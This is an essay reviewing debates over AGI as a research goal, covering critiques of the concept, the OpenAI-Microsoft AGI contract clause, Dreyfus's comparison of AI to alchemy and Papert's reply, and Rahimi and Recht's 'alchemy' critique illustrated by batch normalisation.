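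Vague concepts also "supercharge" bad science by making claims hard to refute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite researchers who presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". No result could count against such a claim unless someone specifies what imagination involves. A related trap is presuming value-neutrality, or treating a judgement about what is desirable as purely technical. Their example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which looks free of opinion even though calling an ability intelligent is partly a judgement that it is worth having.

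In a "goal lottery", luck or money determines what researchers work on. For decades much of the field neglected neural networks while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Neural networks came back in the 2010s partly because available hardware happened to be good at doing many calculations in parallel.

"Generality debt" builds up when developers call a tool general and put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, which is hard to do if the seller claims it works in any environment. In the remaining trap, normalised exclusion, the people affected by AI and experts from other fields have little say in its goals. For example, claims that AI can replace experts in a profession often reach the press without comment from anyone who practises it. Computing costs add to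 the problem, since even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies.

These are real problems, but most of them don't depend on AGI as a goal. The money went into expert systems because companies wanted narrow tools. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes the traps worse, and they support this with examples rather than by comparing researchers who aim at AGI with those who don't. AlphaFold complicates their argument because it is the kind of specific, valuable project they recommend, but it came from a company founded to build general intelligence.

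They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. They still prefer many specific goals, partly because people want AGI as a single unifying vision and partly because the word has picked up too many utopian and dystopian associations. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so this goal could easily create its own illusion of consensus. They answer that democratic deliberation could produce a legitimate version of the goal. That may be true, but the process would be slow.

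### Claims without controls

In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, had learned a map of the world. They gave the model place names and recorded the numbers inside its network. Then they fitted a linear probe, a simple formula, to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. The finding spread quickly on X, and a revised version of the paper made more careful claims. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to systems that nobody thinks understand anything.

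Altmeyer and colleagues began with a small, untrained neural network with random weights. Its input contained the coordinates of places, with noise added, along with many columns of random numbers. A linear probe on this network produced an imperfect but recognisable map, even for places not used to fit the probe. This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the network received the coordinates as input, while Llama-2 received only names. Altmeyer and colleagues think Llama-2's training text very probably contained the coordinates or facts closely correlated with them, but in that case Llama-2 had still learned to connect them with the names.

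They also applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for condensing many columns of data into a few, to interest rates on US government bonds. Although nobody thinks the method understands economics, its first two results closely tracked the average level of rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to judge where the economy is heading.

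Altmeyer and colleagues' experiment with birds is more convincing. They used a language model that other researchers had trained to sort US Federal Reserve statements by whether they leaned towards higher or lower interest rates. They fitted probes that predicted inflation from the model's internal numbers about as well as simple forecasts from past values did. Then they wrote sentences about bird populations in the style of a central bank, including one about the danger of "drifting into dovelation territory". The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising numbers of birds and lower inflation for sentences about falling numbers, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices. It was apparently responding to the language of growth and decline, which is related to inflation in central bankers' speeches but not in sentences about birds.

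Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that meaningful patterns inside a model are not evidence of AGI. They want researchers to start from the null hypothesis that an algorithm is merely reflecting its training data, and to accept a claim of AGI only after a severe test. They have reason to worry about wishful thinking, since in one experiment they cite, people did better at a task when they wrongly believed an AI was helping them.

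The burden of proof reasonably falls on people who claim AGI, but these experiments only bear on claims about what happens inside a model, whereas most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. A probe's failure to distinguish doves from prices does not count against a model's high score on problems that were not in its training data. The null hypothesis also needs to be more precise. Human abilities reflect experience too, so researchers have to specify in advance which results would be too good to attribute to training data.

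### Who gains from a vague goal?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that vagueness helps sustain investment. By "deep hype" he means promises to transform civilisation that are set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now. A technology with a vague purpose can survive disappointment because its promoters can change what they promise, whereas one with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, can clearly fail. His account is theoretical and draws on statements by industry leaders. It explains how investors could keep believing in AGI without good evidence, but people can also hype something that turns out to be real. Some of the promises now have dates. According to Huxiu, Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would be willing to call AGI, though whether it qualifies would depend on his own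 judgement.

For almost seven years, OpenAI's business with Microsoft also depended on the term "AGI". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) described the money as support for building AGI with widely distributed economic benefits. OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, identifies that phrase as the first public trace of the clause. OpenAI later explained on its website that the non-profit's board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI (quoted in VentureBeat, 2023).

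The clause's stated purpose was to leave AGI to the non-profit "and the rest of humanity". In practice, it let one party to the contract decide when the other's rights ran out, using a definition that nobody knew how to test. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that leaving such a question to a board was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle.

The companies then reportedly tried to make the term more concrete. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, about an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues object to this profit test, though it is easier to check than "most economically valuable work".

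In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August.

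In February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but did not disclose it. Two months later they amended the contract. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone. Huxiu's account of the Astra launch supports this reading, reporting that Brockman told a journalist AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

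The vagueness of AGI probably suited OpenAI at first, because OpenAI had the right to declare that AGI had been achieved. Once billions of dollars depended on that declaration, the vagueness became a risk for both OpenAI and Microsoft, and they ended up using calendar dates instead. This is good evidence that AGI is a poor contract term, but much weaker evidence that it is a poor scientific goal, since a contract needs terms that hostile lawyers can't argue about. Medicine, for example, aims at good health, even though that term would also be too vague to trigger a billion-dollar payment.

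### Can a vague concept guide research?

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, and they still argue about whether viruses are alive, but they have worked out how cells divide and how traits pass from parents to children. Doctors have no exact definition of health either. The concept of AGI might also be useful without an exact definition. It helps researchers focus on abilities that narrow AI lacks, such as learning an unfamiliar task or applying knowledge from one field in another, and they can work on these without agreeing on where AGI begins.

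Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also compare intelligence with health, but to show that both involve judgements about what is desirable. They think such concepts can still be useful, and cite work on privacy according to which continuing disagreement is helpful because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. Aguilera Briones relates AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts". These are terms, often from politics, art or morality, that competent people keep disputing because the terms are used to evaluate things as well as describe them. He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, but predicts that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the argument. The conflicting statements around Astra's launch fit that prediction.

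The comparison with life and health is only partly reassuring. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they agree that oak trees are and granite isn't. Human beings are the only widely accepted examples of general intelligence, and LeCun rejects even those. Doctors also spend most of their time on specific aims, such as lowering a patient's blood pressure, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would like AI researchers to do the same. But a doctor can tell that a patient is getting healthier without knowing where perfect health begins. Researchers can likewise tell that one system is more general than another, at least when it does everything the other does and more. These comparisons are enough to guide research, but not to determine whether AGI has arrived.

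Biology has the same difficulty when it needs a yes-or-no answer. In 1976 NASA's Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for life. One experiment added nutrients to the soil and looked for gas that microbes might give off, and the result met the criterion its designers had set in advance for a positive. Most scientists came to attribute the gas to unusual soil chemistry, partly because another instrument found no clear sign of organic molecules. Setting the criterion in advance did not settle the matter, but it let everyone see what the claim was and argue about whether the evidence supported it. Critics cannot do this when someone announces AGI without naming a test.

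## What did Hubert Dreyfus argue when he compared AI to alchemy?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four testable predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

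In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared these predictions with what programs could do eight years later. He was a young philosopher at MIT whose students had been telling him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. Brey (2001) writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked, then recruited him to evaluate its AI programme. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, who led that programme, attacked the report, and RAND released it over their objections.

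### Early success, then a stall

Dreyfus asked how far digital computers could go in playing games, solving problems, translating languages and recognising patterns, leaving aside whether robots could fall in love. He thought work in these areas typically began with a striking success and then ran into unexpected difficulties.

In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw followed it with a more elaborate program, which a ten-year-old novice beat in 35 moves in October 1960. As far as Dreyfus could see, the only improvement in nine years was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board.

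In problem solving, the same three researchers wrote the Logic Theorist, which in 1957 proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Their General Problem Solver came next, but in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not doing so by then.

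Translation had the earliest success and the clearest failure. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that translated text word by word. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation and mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are.

Pattern recognition fits the story less well because, as Dreyfus says, it had no easy early success. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but they could not read an ordinary book. He notes that a few years earlier, flight to the moon had been science fiction, while a print reader had been expected soon. By 1965 the moon project was well under way and there was still no versatile print reader.

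### Three human abilities

Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common source. People avoid them by using three abilities that digital programs lack.

He calls one of them fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of many things one is not attending to. His main example is a chess player thinking aloud for an experiment. The player says he notices an undefended opposing rook, and then works out move by move how to exploit it. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player can't have found the rook by going through all the possibilities. Dreyfus says the player "zeroed in" on the rook because the whole board affected what stood out to him, and only then began "counting out" the alternatives.

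The same ability matters more outside games. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past performance. But the deciding fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program would never finish checking every fact of this kind, but if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered.

A second ability is telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a program to plan a proof in logic by ignoring details at first. Before they began programming, they sorted its twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objects that this sorting was the part that took insight, and people had done it. If a second program did the sorting, it would need its own way to identify what was essential, perhaps from a third program, and so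 on without end.

The remaining ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Both meanings are inexact but precise enough for their purpose. Dreyfus also borrows an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation. Little John finally finds the toy box he was looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this is a playpen because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and that giving the computer an encyclopaedia wouldn't help because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts.

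Dreyfus also thought a machine would face a circular problem in interpreting language. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. A machine that has to make everything definite would need to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any.

### The four areas

Dreyfus used these abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas.

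| Area | Examples | Can digital computers do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables; translating word by word | Yes |
| II. Non-formal | Solving riddles; translating natural language; recognising varied or distorted patterns | No |
| III. Simple formal | Noughts and crosses; draughts; mathematics in which a fixed procedure can settle every question | Yes |
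| IV. Complex formal | Chess; Go; mathematics in which no such procedure exists | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus thought researchers had succeeded in areas I and III and wrongly assumed that the same methods would work in II and IV. The line between the two formal areas is less secure. Chess has exact rules and a finite number of positions, so a computer could in principle solve it completely. Dreyfus admitted that his objection to chess programs was practical, since there are too many possible moves to examine without a sense of where to look. He suggested that people zero in on the promising options while machines count out the possibilities, and he expected such a partnership to be formidable.

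### The comparison with alchemy

The comparison itself takes up only a few lines near the end of the paper, but it draws on everything before it. One can set out the argument like this:

1. AI had real early successes with simple tasks, just as the alchemists succeeded in distilling mercury from what looked like dirt.
2. Researchers assumed that these successes lay on a continuum with human intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement was progress towards it.
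3. They treated every failure as a temporary difficulty, so no failure could count as evidence against the continuum. The alchemists failed to make gold for several hundred years and still did not give up.
4. They were working at the wrong level. Chemical methods cannot turn lead into gold, and breaking thought down into separate, definite operations cannot produce the kinds of intelligence that depend on the three human abilities.
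5. More work of the same kind will therefore not reach the goal.

Dreyfus illustrated the assumed continuum with a parody. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had edited *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology of AI papers. Its opening pages conceded that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, but said there was no reason to suppose that researchers would never reach the human level, since nobody had produced any evidence, argument or proof of an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus rewrote the passage for a fifteenth-century reader. In his version the continuum is one of substances, "suggested by Paracelsus", and the goal is the philosopher's stone, which can transform any element into any other. (Paracelsus was still a small child when the fifteenth century ended, but the joke survives.)

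The parody works against Feigenbaum and Feldman's argument, because the lack of a disproof is a poor reason for optimism. It does not show that AI resembles alchemy in any other way. Someone could have written the same parody about people working on powered flight in 1900, and those people would have been right to continue.

The argument therefore depends mostly on Dreyfus's claim that AI researchers were working at the wrong level. Plenty of successful research begins with easy results and continues through years of failure because the researchers are stubborn. We know that alchemists were wasting their time on gold because chemistry and physics later explained why their methods couldn't work. Those sciences also explain why the mercury misled them, since it was already in the ore and extracting it was not a small transmutation. Nobody in 1965 had a comparable theory of intelligence. Dreyfus's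 evidence was about ten years of disappointing programs and descriptions of what thinking is like for the person doing it. He acknowledged that he could not set a limit on what clever programming might achieve by approximation.

He also concedes that the alchemists' goal was possible even though their method was wrong, a point that people who use "alchemy" as an insult tend to leave out. "After all, three hundred years later we did get gold from lead," he writes, though only after researchers had stopped working on the alchemists' level and had reached chemistry and then the nucleus of the atom.

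### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote the angriest response. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he accuses Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong. He was defending his own field and his own robot, which Dreyfus had mocked for taking minutes to pick up a block, but several of Papert's objections are good.

Papert separates three claims that Dreyfus tends to mix together. The first is that digital computers have a limit somewhere. Papert replies that this is useless unless one says where, since neither a computer nor a person can draw a round square. The second is that the field had stalled. Papert points out that Dreyfus relied heavily on an anthology of the earliest work, and argues that an outsider can easily mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes,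 while later contributors might work only on metals. The third is that the limit was near. Dreyfus inferred this from small programs on small machines without asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert also says that the print reader's problems were economic, and that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget.

Papert also identifies two fallacies. In the "superhuman human" fallacy, a critic holds a machine to a standard that people don't meet. The betting program will sometimes overlook a decisive fact about a horse, but so will every human gambler. In the "unthinkable" fallacy, the critic can't think of a program for some task and concludes that none exists. Papert's answer to the supposed circle of words and contexts is a pair of equations:

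$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

Neither x nor y can be found first, but solving the equations together gives x = 100 and y = 1. This shows that two things can depend on each other and still be determined. The example doesn't show how to write such equations for a paragraph of English, and Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

Dreyfus's table also relies on a mistaken claim about draughts. He put the game in the easy formal area partly because a program could supposedly explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert gives the average number of legal moves in draughts as about seven, so looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion, sequences. At a million a second, that would take roughly 2,500 years. Draughts programs played well without exploring everything. Chess, with about thirty legal moves per position,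 is much harder, but the difference is one of degree.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program beat him soundly. An AI newsletter printed the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's paper, that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right that the sentence described the programs of 1965, but he had also written that significant developments in chess and the other activities of area IV would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and MacHack ran on an ordinary digital one. Papert argued that if MacHack was a significant development, Dreyfus's method for finding the limit had failed. If it wasn't, the limit lay beyond what most human players can do, and researchers had no reason to worry about it yet.

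### How the table has fared

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It won mainly by what Dreyfus called counting out, on a scale he hadn't thought practical. He had allowed that only experiments could determine how far faster machines would get, but he suspected the limit was near. He was wrong about that, but his account of how humans play may still be right, because Deep Blue didn't play the way they do.

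Go is a worse case for Dreyfus than chess. It has far more possible moves, and brute search never got programs to the top level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining search with neural networks that had learned from a very large number of games. The networks picked out promising moves and evaluated positions, and the search worked through the consequences. In his table, Dreyfus says that Go requires "global intuition and detailed counting out", which fairly describes this design, but he thought that digital computers could supply only the counting.

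Translation belongs to area II, where the entry in the table for kinds of program is simply "None". For a long time he looked right. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, explains that the expert systems of the 1980s often broke down in new situations because the specialists who supplied their rules also relied on common sense that nobody had written down. That is very close to what Dreyfus had predicted. Then researchers stopped writing rules and trained neural networks on examples. Mitchell lists translation between hundreds of languages among the things that have turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Current language models also routinely work out from context which kind of pen a sentence is about. (Bar-Hillel's own sentence is no longer a good test, since it is famous enough to be in their training text.)

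The table is wrong about chess, Go and translation if it is read as a claim about all digital computers, but it is much more accurate about programs made of explicit rules, with chess as the main exception. Dreyfus treated these as the same claim because in 1965 almost everyone who tried to make a digital computer intelligent did it by writing rules.

### Are neural networks the machine he asked for?

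Dreyfus did not rule out machine intelligence. He assumed that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations for its chemistry. He dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest would take far too long. He put his hopes in a different kind of computer, imagined by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Its parts would not have simple, easily described functions, and it would work naturally with patterns, concepts and vague similarities. Dreyfus thought that only Shannon had seen how deep the problem went.

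Neural networks fit Shannon's description quite well. Usually nobody can say what a single weight in an LLM is for, and the network responds to many features of a text at once without a written rule for any of them. But these networks run on digital computers, and Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity "by definition". He wrongly assumed that a machine with definite operations can represent only definite things. The number 0.62 is definite, but it can stand for a vague resemblance between two words. Papert had made a similar point in 1968, noting that x can be definite as a symbol and indefinite as a number.

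The success of neural networks is also awkward for Papert. In the same reply he dismissed as "romantic" the researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. The next year he and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, which showed that an early type of neural network could solve only very limited kinds of problem. An LLM starts with random weights, and nobody programs its abilities one by one. Papert was right that far more computing power might make a difference, but he expected programmers to use it for explicit knowledge and logic.

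Dreyfus did not think the neural networks that became popular again in the 1980s had solved the problem. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a revised edition of his best-known book, he accepted that a network can learn from examples without anyone stating rules. But there are always many ways to generalize from examples to new cases, and he argued that a network would generalize in ways that make sense to people only if it shared enough of their needs, their desires and their kind of body.

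This argument comes from phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts from how people experience the world. Brey finds it unclear whether Dreyfus meant that intelligence always requires a body or only that it requires one to develop. He considers the first claim implausible for abstract reasoning, since people who are paralysed or have lost limbs can still reason. He takes the second more seriously, because children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle. LLMs now provide some evidence against the second claim, since they became fluent in language without bodies. People with bodies wrote the training text, so the models may have acquired the results of bodily experience second-hand, but that would still mean that text can give a machine much of what Dreyfus thought it needed.

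### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus's objection to the assumed continuum is the part of the 1965 paper that has aged best. He found an early version of it in Bar-Hillel's report on machine translation. Bar-Hillel wrote that researchers had solved many problems in their first year and felt that a working system was close, without realising that they had solved the simplest problems and that the few remaining were very hard. Dreyfus added that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

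Bar-Hillel later named this the first-step fallacy. In a 2012 article that Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus defined it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI ever since their first work, so that any improvement counts as progress, however trivial. Dreyfus credited the tree comparison to his brother Stuart, who described a monkey climbing the tree.

It is a fallacy to infer from a success alone that one is on the right path, but some successes are first steps. We can tell in advance that climbing the tree will take us no higher than its top. With a computer program, it helps to ask whether extending the same method brings new abilities or only improves the old one. Deep Blue could have become ten times stronger at chess without getting any closer to translating a sentence. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include both Deep Blue and GPT-3, but they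 are quite different by this test. GPT-3's successors have gained a much broader range of abilities using related methods, though GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

Mitchell lists this first among four fallacies that she thinks make even experts overconfident. Another is that intelligence is all in the brain, so matching the brain's computing capacity and finding the right software would be enough to reproduce it. Like Dreyfus, she argues that human thought depends on the body, and she adds that it also depends on emotions and social life. Her evidence includes research suggesting that people understand many abstract ideas through physical ones. That evidence is about how human intelligence works, and a machine might reach the same abilities in another way.

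Mitchell takes the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then believed that the names were accurate. He suggested renaming such a part G0034 and seeing whether the programmers could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset may have learned statistical shortcuts that work only on that dataset, but journalists will report that computers read better than humans.

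The remaining fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to play draughts like an adult and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell agrees, and gives the example of charades, which is easy for people but was far beyond any AI in 2021. The warning is sound, but it does not identify which tasks will stay hard. When Dreyfus wrote in 1965, translation was one of the main examples of something that people do easily and digital computers could not do. By 2021, Mitchell listed it among the things that are hard for people and relatively easy for machines.

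## Is today's AI a craft that works without a theory?

Unlike Dreyfus, many people who call AI alchemy complain only that researchers have recipes that work but can't explain why they work. That could be true even if AGI arrived next year, just as glassmakers made good glass for centuries without knowing why it was transparent.

Terry Winograd made the complaint in 1977, a few years after he wrote a symbolic AI program that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks. Mitchell quotes him as writing that AI was at the stage of "pouring together different combinations of substances and seeing what happens". Winograd meant this partly as encouragement, because the alchemists' practical experience gave others the data to develop chemistry. Mitchell also quotes Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, who made the same complaint in 2017, after most researchers had moved from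 hand-written rules to neural networks. He called current work "not a science but a kind of alchemy".

### Rahimi and Recht's speech

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper published ten years earlier. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had produced useful results, including in metallurgy and glass-making, but pointed out that alchemists also believed in transmutation. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that affect health care and public debate.

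Much of Rahimi's evidence concerned gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. He described a team whose training collapsed after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. In two other cases, changing the order in which a computer added the same numbers led gradient descent to very different solutions. Gradient descent also failed to settle at a minimum on a network with only two layers.

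The following week Rahimi and Recht corrected part of this in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). A colleague had found that the new rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into exactly 1, which made the program divide by zero. This was an ordinary software bug, not evidence about gradient descent. Another colleague suspected that the two-layer problem was unrealistically hard, but Rahimi and Recht got similar behaviour from a much easier version.

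The addendum also explains that they used "alchemy" for a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. They used "rigour" to mean controlled experiments, like those physicists run, more than new theorems. They wanted researchers to run such experiments instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up. They also worried that researchers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it. Another training procedure that reduces the training error faster can then do worse on new cases, because nobody chose the network to suit it. This makes it hard to tell how much of a success is due to the network and how much to the procedure.

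Rahimi, D. Sculley and others at Google developed these ideas in a short 2018 position paper. They argued that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of results, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. One remedy is the ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. When other researchers did this to a leading translation program, it translated better without most of its complexity. Another remedy is to report results separately for different kinds of case, since an overall gain can hide a loss on some kinds. The same year, Chollet complained that people used "folklore and magic spells" to choose learning rates, which set the size of each step in gradient descent.

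### Do inventions come before theories?

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. This happens, he said, because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He compared criticising deep learning for lacking a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines decades later.

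He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Neural networks had no mathematical guarantee that training would converge on a good answer, and he says machine-learning researchers abandoned them for more than ten years partly for that reason, even though they worked. He compared this to looking under a street light for car keys you know you dropped somewhere else.

LeCun's examples show that a technology can be sound without a theory, but they are a weaker reply to Rahimi and Recht, who mostly wanted better experiments. The Wright brothers, for example, had no complete theory of flight. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings in it, so they knew which shapes gave more lift and by how much. LeCun's list also contains only inventions that worked, and leaves out the alchemists' attempts to make gold,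 which later theory showed to be hopeless.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on a theoretical computer science blog, partly agrees with LeCun. It accepts that people with a practical goal should use whatever works, but argues that people who want to understand something often do well to start with the simplest case and build from there. Its author, who teaches cryptography, compares alchemy with cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. This comparison is less reassuring for AI than the steam engine, because a bad engine stops, while a weak cipher seems to work until somebody breaks it. People considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable for about three centuries. AI systems can have similar hidden weaknesses when developers have tested them only on familiar cases.

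### The case of batch normalisation

Rahimi's best example was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. Developers usually train a network on small batches of examples. At chosen layers, batch normalisation takes each number the network computes, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If the number is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four examples in a batch, the next layer receives roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It would receive the same values if the originals were 102, 104, 106 and 108.

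Batch normalisation can greatly shorten training. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a set of notes on a talk about the technique, reports that it cut training time in one case from thirty days to fifteen, and then to three because it allowed larger steps. By 2025 the technique had won its own test-of-time award.

Ioffe and Szegedy explained the success of batch normalisation as a reduction in "internal covariate shift". The inputs to each layer depend on the weights of earlier layers, which change at every step of training, so each layer has to keep adapting to a shifting distribution of inputs. Batch normalisation was supposed to help by keeping that distribution stable.

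For several years, this reasonable-sounding explanation was little more than a guess. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that the original paper never specified how to measure the shift, but that later papers repeated the explanation as fact. They admitted passing off speculation as explanation in some of their own papers.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by training three versions of an image-recognition network: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after the normalisation so that the distribution of inputs kept shifting. If batch normalisation helped by keeping the distribution steady, the noise should have removed the benefit. The noisy network had far more shift than the one without batch normalisation, yet it still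 trained better. They also found about as much shift in networks with ordinary batch normalisation as in those without it, or even more.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation smooths the "loss landscape", in which a network's weights are a position on a map and its error is the height of the ground there. On smooth ground, the downhill direction changes little over a short distance, so gradient descent can safely take longer steps. Other ways of normalising the numbers helped just as much, including some that increased the shift.

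This may be only part of the answer. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that the technique helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) mentions a finding that, in networks with shortcuts between layers, batch normalisation makes the network rely on its shorter paths early in training. Other researchers have since listed several separate benefits of batch normalisation and tried to get them without it, which they could hardly have done while they believed the original explanation.

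The episode supports Rahimi's complaint. For three years the field used a method that worked but had a bad explanation of why, and the experiment that exposed the problem could have been done in 2015. The episode also suggests that the problem can be fixed. Within six months of the speech, Santurkar and colleagues published the kind of simple, controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for.

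### People who accept the comparison

Some people who build AI are happy to call it alchemy. In May 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described training as "a process of maybe alchemy or transmutation" that refines raw data. When someone asked whether ChatGPT had surprised him even though he had built it, he replied, according to VentureBeat, that OpenAI had built only a process that builds it, and that the result was so mysterious that one could study it for years.

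The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert meant the comparison with alchemy as a criticism. He told VentureBeat that the people building AI think what they are doing is magical. LeCun, without naming Gilbert, posted that people who think theory has magical properties were dismissing real engineering as alchemy. Gilbert replied that LeCun belongs to an older generation that had to fight to have its methods accepted as science, and that "the alchemists are now in charge." In his view, much of the money and energy now comes from people who sincerely believe they are inaugurating a new era of superintelligence and care much less about theory.

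Gilbert also disputed LeCun's history, arguing that older engineering rested on natural science. Dam builders understand water whatever the size of the dam, he said, whereas language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". LeCun is right about the steam engine, which was in use for about a century before Carnot's theory of it. Gilbert's point about size is stronger, but a model's size makes experiments expensive but not impossible. Gilbert's claim about motives is hard to check, and it matters less than it seems, because someone can hope for a new era of consciousness and still run careful experiments. Newton did a great deal of alchemy, as *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* points out in its defence of the comparison.

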